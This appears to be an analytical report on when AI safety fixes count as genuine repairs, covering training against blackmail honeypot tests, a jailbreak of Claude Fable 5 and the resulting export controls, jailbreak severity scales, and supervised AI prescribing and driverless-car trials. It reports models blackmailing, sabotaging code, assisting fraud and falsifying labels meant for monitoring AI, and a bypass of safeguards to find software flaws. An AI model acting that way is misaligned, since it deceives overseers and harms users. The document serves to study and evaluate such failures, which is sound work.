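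The training almost eliminated the fault on the original honeypot tests, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. A developer who had run only the honeypot tests would have seen good results and had little reason to test further.

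Another set of training data worked better. It consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the model answered carefully. The model had no tools and no temptation of its own. Yet this data matched the best honeypot result with about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of about 85 million. The model trained on it also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

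The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the honeypot rate was 19%, barely below where it started.

Other training also improved behavior in situations it didn't cover. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety training conversations also made the model's honeypot results improve faster, even though it never needed the tools.

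The researchers think that because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat, the model fell back on its original training text, including fiction about AIs, when it acted as an agent. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. A developer can therefore easily run a new test by changing the AI's name. If the fault returns, the developer has suppressed it only in a narrow setting.

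Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but that score is better evidence of how Opus 4.5 behaves in other situations than of how Haiku 4.5 does, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

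A test can lose some of its value even if nobody deliberately trains on it. When a developer picks the version of a model that scores best out of many, part of its advantage may be luck or a peculiarity of the test. This risk applies to Kutasov and colleagues' work, because they tried many sets of training data and judged them partly by their honeypot scores. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem by using models whose original training came before Anthropic published the scenarios.

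They consider direct training on a known fault sensible when the problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak. It is a mistake to treat a symptom of a broad problem as the whole problem. They also acknowledge that even their broader methods can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tested.

A year after the blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures that a perfect score on the blackmail test would not have revealed. In new scenarios, models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

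A developer who claims a repair should keep some tests away from the people doing the training, write new ones after each mitigation, and publish both sets of scores. If the score improves on the old tests but not on the new ones, the mitigation has only patched the failures already tested for and doesn't count as a repair.

### Eighteen days of export controls

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a single reported jailbreak, and Anthropic responded to the jailbreak with a patch. Anthropic had received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 12, three days after the model's release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called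 this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Lutnick gave a broader reason for the order. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

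Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the technique as a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a finding. The administration's view was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 security researchers publicly opposed the ban because it hampered legitimate defensive work, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

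On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but the case for restoring it rested on who its users were. They were allowed to use the model without Fable's filter, so a way past that filter hardly mattered for them.

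Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

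This lifted the licence requirement for both models, but access to Mythos 5 remained narrower than at launch. Associated Press (2026) reported that only US organisations approved by the government could use it. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other domestic and international partners.

### Two readings of the decision

On one reading, the repair and the commitments justified lifting the controls. The government had acted because of a specific bypass, Anthropic had blocked it, and the government's own testers had checked the result. The release also had a good deal of evidence behind it before the order interrupted it, including thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards. If the bypass was the only new reason for concern, fixing it could reasonably return the release to where it stood before the order.

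But the published figure is evidence only of a patch, because Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked the specific technique from the report and published no figure for new variations. It also didn't say how many attempts it had made. If the classifier stopped exactly 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's claim that the remaining answers weren't useful is therefore at least as important as the block rate. Anthropic also relies on account monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

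The commitments addressed the problem that someone would find another jailbreak, which no patch could prevent. Anthropic promised government testers early access to new models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share significant jailbreaks quickly. These promises and the right to reimpose controls may have justified the decision better than the classifier did.

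On the other reading, there was little to repair. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out that Kimi is openly available and agrees that the bypass was minor, though based on very limited knowledge of the details. If a foreign intelligence service could get the same help from a model it could download, keeping Fable 5 from that service would have achieved almost nothing.

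If this argument is right, the restriction never had much basis, and lifting it corrected a mistake. The new classifier would then have added hardly any protection while blocking more harmless coding work. Anthropic had commercial reasons to accept that tradeoff, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not offer customers its best model during the standoff.

Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless. Its comparison is limited because strong and weak models perform similarly on easy tasks. The flaws in Amazon's report were simple and already known, so finding them doesn't show what the technique might do with a harder target. A better test would use the bypass to look for flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, but did not describe such a test when it announced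 Fable's return.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". They had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, so their praise is equally consistent with Fable having been safe enough all along and with the repair having worked.

A later outside test is evidence that Fable's safeguards work in general. In July, FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert help against each of four models, using more than 60 publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, so a narrow bypass like Amazon's wouldn't have counted. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the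 rule of three, up to about 3 in 1,000 random attacks of this kind could still be universal jailbreaks for Fable.

On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this bypass gave attackers little help. The stronger claim, that the government had no good reason to act, is harder to assess because officials never published their evidence. At a congressional hearing in July, export control chief Jeffrey Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review across government departments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to withdraw the order. Because officials did not state a condition for lifting the controls, nobody outside the talks could check whether Anthropic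 had met one.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Ratings depend on four scores and run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

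| Score | Low when | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers greatly speed up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | Anyone can look it up |

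If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. They can then use their judgement to raise the level, but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

A jailbreak's rating can fall without any repair, because the capability it adds depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone discover the flaw just before then would have been severe. Today every scanner can detect the flaw, so the same jailbreak would add no capability.

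By Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings, the bypass added no capability, so it would have scored CJS-0. Officials who thought the technique might also work on harder flaws would have scored it higher. The scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have made clear that both sides needed an experiment comparing the model with weaker ones on difficult targets.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a very similar framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, assessors score the same four qualities from zero to three, and the capability gain score sets both an upper and a lower limit on the overall rating. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

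A common scale would help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but they could still choose a convenient score. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own timetables for fixes. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he adds that they don't guarantee to act on any particular finding. Both scales also grade the jailbreak rather than the fix, so someone has to check the fix by trying new variations and scoring any that still get through.

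### ChatGPT's mental health restrictions

OpenAI made a much broader claim of repair in October 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax most of the related restrictions on ChatGPT. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*). According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), the chatbot would get more personality and fulfil requests it had previously blocked, eventually including erotica for verified adults.

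If OpenAI had restricted everyone because it couldn't tell who was at risk, a reliable way to recognise people in distress would let it loosen the rules for everyone else. Whether the mitigation counted as a repair would then depend on how many people in distress the new tools missed. But Altman announced the fix early. Keegan observed in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that Altman had presented a 120-day plan for protecting such users just over a month earlier.

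Later that month, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of a crisis. Deepfake Watch reports that 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates show how large the problem was, but not that OpenAI had mitigated it, because they give no trend over time and measure users' distress rather than the quality of ChatGPT's replies.

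Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, raised this objection in a New York Times essay and called on the company to publish the evidence behind its claim. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports his view that OpenAI wasn't doing enough about these problems. His demand for evidence was reasonable because the company could have released figures from before and after the changes without exposing anyone's conversations.

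A December 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times notes that OpenAI had introduced a model meant to push back against delusions and encourage users to take breaks, and that independent tests found it significantly better. But some users found it cold, and the company relaxed the protections. The good results therefore came from a more restricted version. Altman wanted the next version to have more of what people had liked about GPT-4o, an older model, so OpenAI needed to test it with the warmer personality switched on.

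OpenAI's other safeguard, age prediction, addressed a different risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages and would give the under-18 version to anyone whose age was uncertain. This could keep children away from adult content, but it couldn't identify an adult in crisis. Altman told critics that giving adults more freedom did not mean weakening the mental health protections. If that was true, OpenAI could have said which restrictions it was lifting and which it was keeping.

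In November 2025, seven more parties sued OpenAI over users' experiences, with claims including wrongful death and negligence. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had filed a similar case in August, according to PolitiFact. The allegations are serious, but they are poor evidence of whether the October repair worked, because the harm behind a November lawsuit may well have happened before the repair. A direct test would have clinicians write new conversations, including long ones in which a user's condition gradually worsens, and compare the replies of the restricted and relaxed versions.

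## Supervised use and the conditions for ending it

Clinicians who write test conversations can include only the dangers they think of. Real users introduce others when they leave out facts that a test writer would have supplied, or use a feature for something its designers never considered. Supervised use lets a developer learn from these users while someone can still step in.

In January 2026, Utah let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. Medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and suggested many safeguards, but the state still made changes after the launch. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, lists a drug removed from the programme, clearer procedures for certain other drugs and stricter rules on continuity of care. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions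 Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state eventually dropped two drugs.

Real use also shows how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited release meant to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse while still letting legitimate users finish normal work. OpenAI acknowledged that no evaluation can represent every real workflow.

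### Gathering evidence and preventing harm

People may check an AI system's work to find out how good it is or to catch its errors before they hurt someone. Supervision meant to gather evidence can end once another hundred cases would no longer change anyone's mind. That reason for stopping doesn't apply when the supervision is itself the safeguard, just as a year without misuse doesn't justify switching off a working classifier.

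Most supervision does both jobs, so it is easy to use the record of one to argue about the other. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its members, the board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new drug interactions. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

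The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that the programme was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. This was a good reason to let the programme continue, but it would not justify removing the physicians, because it attributes the safety to them. Before they could be removed, the state separately required Doctronic to demonstrate consistent safety in the first phase, with every disagreement between the system and a physician analysed and scored for risk.

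Utah's programmes partly separate the two purposes by changing when physicians review prescriptions. In the first phase, they review each one before it goes out, which both prevents harm and produces evidence. In the second, they review it afterwards, so the patient loses most of the protection but the state still learns about every case. Any harm in the second phase is also much stronger evidence about the system than about the reviewer.

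### Crediting the system or the supervisor

Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions under supervision and none of them causes harm. This record describes the system fairly well if the supervisor never intervened. But if the supervisor stopped 20 harmful actions, the system's own failure rate was at least 2%, and a developer's report of "1,000 actions without harm" describes how well the system and supervisor worked together. If the system attempts 21 harmful actions per 1,000 and the supervisor usually catches 20, removing the supervisor would multiply the harm by 21.

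The developer has to count the supervisor's interventions and also ask what would have happened without each one. A count alone doesn't separate interventions that stopped an action that would have turned out fine from those that may have prevented a disaster.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So of every 100 requests, the physicians disagreed with six or seven renewals that the system would have sent to a pharmacy on its own. For the other 28, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), physicians considered the system's caution justified 69% of the time and excessive 31%. Excessive caution sends about nine patients in every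 100 to a doctor unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but much less worrying than the disputed renewals.

The six or seven disputed renewals were not necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. According to the state's slides, the reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other, so much of the 9% may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could settle the question if outside doctors judged the disputed cases without knowing which decisions came from the AI.

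Driverless cars offer a more developed method. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car and takes over when necessary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Matthew Schwall and colleagues at the driverless car company Waymo, covers 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in Arizona. When a driver had taken over, the researchers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 really happened and 29 occurred only in simulation. The simulated figure depends on assumptions, such as how other drivers would have reacted, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that every intervention was unnecessary.

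### Why checkers miss more as errors become rarer

Even a careful count is too low if supervisors overlook errors, and they tend to overlook more as a system improves. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. A falling number of interventions can therefore mean that the system has improved, that supervisors have stopped looking closely, or both.

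Trust has a similar effect. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers operated a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. Those whose system was consistently reliable noticed about a third of its failures, compared with about four fifths for those whose system varied in reliability. The difference disappeared when watching the automation was their only task, which is an argument against giving supervisors other work.

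Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. Doctors who see an AI system's prescription before judging it are in much the same position, so their agreement rate probably overstates the system's accuracy. It would be safer to have them decide on a treatment first and then compare it with the system's.

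Lapses in supervision can be fatal. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers.

One remedy is to plant known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted errors and eight real ones, the system has probably made about ten real errors, provided the planted ones were as hard to spot. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires the company to report how often physicians agree with its system, but doesn't require planted errors. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether a physician agreed after thinking about the case or clicked "approve" out of habit.

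### Four ways to end supervision

| Supervision ends | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Everyone can plan for it | The date arrives even if nobody has learned much |
| After a number of clean cases | Outsiders can easily check it | Easy cases count as much as hard ones |
| When a measured rate reaches a limit | It depends on how well the system works | A small sample or a lenient grader can produce a pass |
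| When someone judges the system ready | It can take account of surprises | Outsiders can't check it, and commercial pressure can influence it |

These conditions work better in combination. A minimum number of weeks gives delayed side effects time to appear, a minimum number of cases keeps the developer from relying on too few, and a required rate stops a bad system from advancing just because time has passed. A person with authority to refuse can still respond to a problem that nobody thought to measure.

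Doctronic's agreement reduces supervision mainly according to the number of cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, calls for physicians to check the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Physicians then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement names several benchmarks, including the rate at which physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them, so the 91% in the early results does not determine whether Doctronic can move to the second phase.

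A later agreement with Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, does set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fail the first test. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Legion handles a narrower set of medicines, but it shows how much the decision to end supervision depends on whether the agreement set a pass mark in advance.

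In July, KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that Doctronic expected to switch soon to fully automated refills. In October, Origo reported that physicians were still approving every renewal. The state may have been waiting for more patients or for the independent evaluation. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, had urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe and effective. Their condition concerns who produces the evidence, which Legion's precise percentages don't cover.

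Utah's newest pilot combines all four kinds of condition. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began letting its AI system issue new prescriptions for acne, something Doctronic's system may not do. Under the plan described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until it reaches 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. Beyond 500 patients, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Reviewers will keep checking every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a doctor.

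The plan also includes some independent oversight. Nolla met the licensing board before launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. ABC News describes the second-stage reviews as at least weekly, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them as daily. If reviews are weekly rather than daily, a patient with a bad reaction could use the wrong cream for several more days.

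### What a hundred clean prescriptions show

If a system writes 100 prescriptions without an error, its error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 without an error, it could be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 600 wrong prescriptions if 100,000 people later used the system.

Nolla's 95% condition allows more than that, since the company can pass the first stage with five disagreements in 100. A hundred patients are too few to reliably distinguish a system that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time from one they would disagree with 4% of the time. The first has about an 18% chance of passing by luck, and the second would fail about one time in five.

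But the company already has some evidence. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that the pilot was a chance to try the system live. Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If that evidence is good, the first 100 patients are mainly a check that nothing goes badly wrong in the move to live prescribing. A hundred cases would reveal a large problem, since a fault that affects one patient in 20 would have a 99% chance of appearing at least once.

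This is probably enough for ordinary errors in treating acne. The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne and only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient can stop using a cream or message a physician at any time. Irritated skin in a few hundred people would be a real harm, but easier access to treatment could outweigh it, particularly for people who would otherwise go without care.

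The pilot's exclusions deserve more caution. Its rules bar the system from treating people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, for example, and treating one of them by mistake could do more harm than peeling skin. If only ten of the first 500 patients belong to an excluded group and the system correctly turns all ten away, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such people (at that rate, it would have a 5% chance of catching all ten). The state could cheaply add more test cases by using actors or invented patients who reveal a pregnancy late or ambiguously.

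The monthly sample in the third stage is also more likely to detect common errors than rare ones. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reviews 100 of them, the sample will almost certainly include an error if the error rate is 5%. If the rate is 0.6%, more than half of the monthly samples would contain no errors. Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch some of the errors the sample misses, but only when patients recognise a problem and report it.

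Doctronic's programme is harder to justify with numbers of this size. Its list of nearly 200 medicines includes blood thinners such as apixaban and a drug for irregular heartbeat, where a missed interaction can kill. An error rate of up to 1.2% would still be plausible after 250 patients with no errors, and up to 0.24% after 1,250, which would mean as many as 240 errors in 100,000 renewals. If the 1,250 patients were spread evenly across the list, each drug would have about six, and six renewals without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 39%. In practice, common drugs will have many more cases than rare ones, so the state could end supervision one group of drugs at a time, starting with those that have the most cases and whose errors would do the least harm.

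Clinicians also make mistakes, and Doctronic claims in its proposal that they often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If the system makes fewer serious errors than they do, requiring a physician for every refill may do more harm than good. The right threshold is therefore how well patients would fare without the system, including those who would get no care at all. Measuring that would require a comparison group of ordinary refills, graded in the same way. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, accepts that AI should meet the high standards set for humans but doubts that it can, and the comparison would test this directly.

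Completing the count for one use also shouldn't end supervision for new uses. Fadul hopes to extend the acne service to patients as young as 13, and Nolla is considering adding birth control. Data from adults using acne creams can't provide the evidence needed for either.

### Two releases that ended on a judgement

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019, it announced the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and misleading news. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it watched for abuse and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions.

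This use was only loosely supervised, because the published versions were open-weight models. When the company released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was weak evidence that misuse hadn't happened, because the company had no record of what people did on their own computers. The finding also concerned smaller models, which are less useful to a propagandist.

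The other findings were mixed. OpenAI could detect the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too low to rely on detection alone. Readers found the full model's output somewhat more convincing than that of the 355-million-parameter version, and outside researchers showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce their propaganda. OpenAI had announced no conditions for release in February, so these results could not be checked against any. The nine-month delay gave other people time to study the risks, and in August two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full-sized model. By November, withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little, which was perhaps a better reason to publish it than the absence of observed misuse.

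OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for 13 days before launching it publicly on July 9, 2026. The preview began on June 26, when OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and shared their names with officials. OpenAI announced the same day that it planned to make the model generally available in the coming weeks, so it set the approximate date before the preview had produced any results.

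OpenAI published a good deal about the model beforehand. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, its most capable version, Sol, found flaws and some building blocks for attacks but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and outside experts it had hired were trying to find more. This work is better evidence about misuse than the preview could provide, since the trusted partners had little reason to attack the safeguards. The preview was better suited to measuring how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

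The grounds for ending the preview are much less clear. Dawn, citing Axios, reported that the Commerce Department had approved the launch after additional government testing, under a voluntary oversight framework that the president had recently created. Cyprus Mail added that OpenAI had met with officials. The White House and the Commerce Department didn't respond to requests for comment. OpenAI's June announcement didn't specify a number of users, error rate or length of time that would justify wider access, and neither did the reports of the launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the preview produced reassuring evidence or merely no alarming evidence in two weeks.

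Some secrecy is reasonable, because a government that publishes its hacking tests helps attackers and future developers prepare for them. But officials could have kept the test secret and still published the basis for their decision: how many partners took part, how many serious problems they found, and whether each had a fix. OpenAI argued that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps tools from the people who need them. Publishing the basis for the decision would have made it harder to prolong the preview without a reason, which would also have served OpenAI's aim.

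### From the safety driver to the empty seat

For more than a decade, California has regulated when companies can operate self-driving cars without human supervision. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Companies that test with safety drivers must report each year how often the driver took over or the system switched itself off. Companies have some discretion about which of these interventions to include, and a company that tests on quiet roads will look better than one that tests in city traffic.

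Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its permit to test without a driver in 2020 and its DMV deployment permit in 2021. In August 2023, California's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet while the DMV investigated.

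On the night of October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software had misclassified the type of collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Years of driving with safety drivers were unlikely to reveal that fault, because the safety driver would normally take control after a crash, before the car could make the error. Waymo's method of simulating what happens after a takeover could in principle have caught it, but only if someone had simulated the moments after a collision with a pedestrian underneath the car. Cruise had also driven several million miles without a person at the wheel by then, but that is far too few to measure how often rare and terrible events occur, as RAND researchers calculated for deaths.

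On October 24, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with another regulator. Regulators can rely on a safe driving record only as far as the company is willing to report what went wrong, and the same is true of the monthly reports Utah receives from Doctronic and Nolla.

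The suspension left Cruise's permit for testing with safety drivers in place, so California could restore the earlier level of supervision within a day without banning the technology. Being able to reverse the decision to end supervision is a strong reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence when making it. OpenAI could not reverse its decision once it had published GPT-2.

Supervision didn't end completely when the safety drivers left, either. After the suspension, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, disclosed that remote staff had been assisting the cars 2–4% of the time. The company had replaced the safety driver in each car with a smaller number of remote staff, who could give a car guidance but couldn't brake for it. Anyone using Cruise's record to argue for running cars without remote staff would have had to count the times those staff had helped.

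The DMV's overhaul of its rules, proposed in April 2025, requires at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A company that completes 50,000 miles without a crash could still have an underlying rate of about one crash per 17,000 miles, whereas American drivers have about one reported crash per 500,000 miles. The minimum keeps out companies with almost no experience, but the DMV still has to use its judgement and the rest of the application to decide. The overhaul also lets the department respond to a problem by limiting a company's fleet size, area, speed or driving in bad weather, so officials no longer have to choose between a full suspension and an informal agreement like the one that halved Cruise's fleet.

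## How changes in the system undo an earlier result

A self-driving car company can complete its required test miles and update its cars' software the following week, so that the cars no longer run the software that was tested. Chatbots can change quickly too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the model's first year.

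Some drift comes from the AI system itself rather than its surroundings. Developers may update the model or change only its instructions and tools. Customers may fine-tune it, training it further on their own data. Faults can arise in serving (running the model for users). The system can also change during a single long conversation or as it stores memories about a user.

How much of an earlier safe result survives depends on what the result was about.

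| Change | Result about ability | Result about disposition | Result about safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Needs a new test, since training may have added ability | Needs a new test | Needs new attacks |
| New instructions | Usually still applies | Needs a new test | Refusals need a new test, outside classifiers less so |
| New tools | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
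| Customer fine-tuning | Applies only if the testers also tried fine-tuning | Doesn't apply to the customer's version | Applies only to safeguards outside the model |
| Serving fault | Usually still applies | Uncertain for the affected requests | Uncertain, especially if the fault reaches the classifiers |
| Long conversation or stored memory | Usually still applies | Applies only to the lengths and memories tested | Applies only to the lengths and memories tested |

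### Deliberate updates

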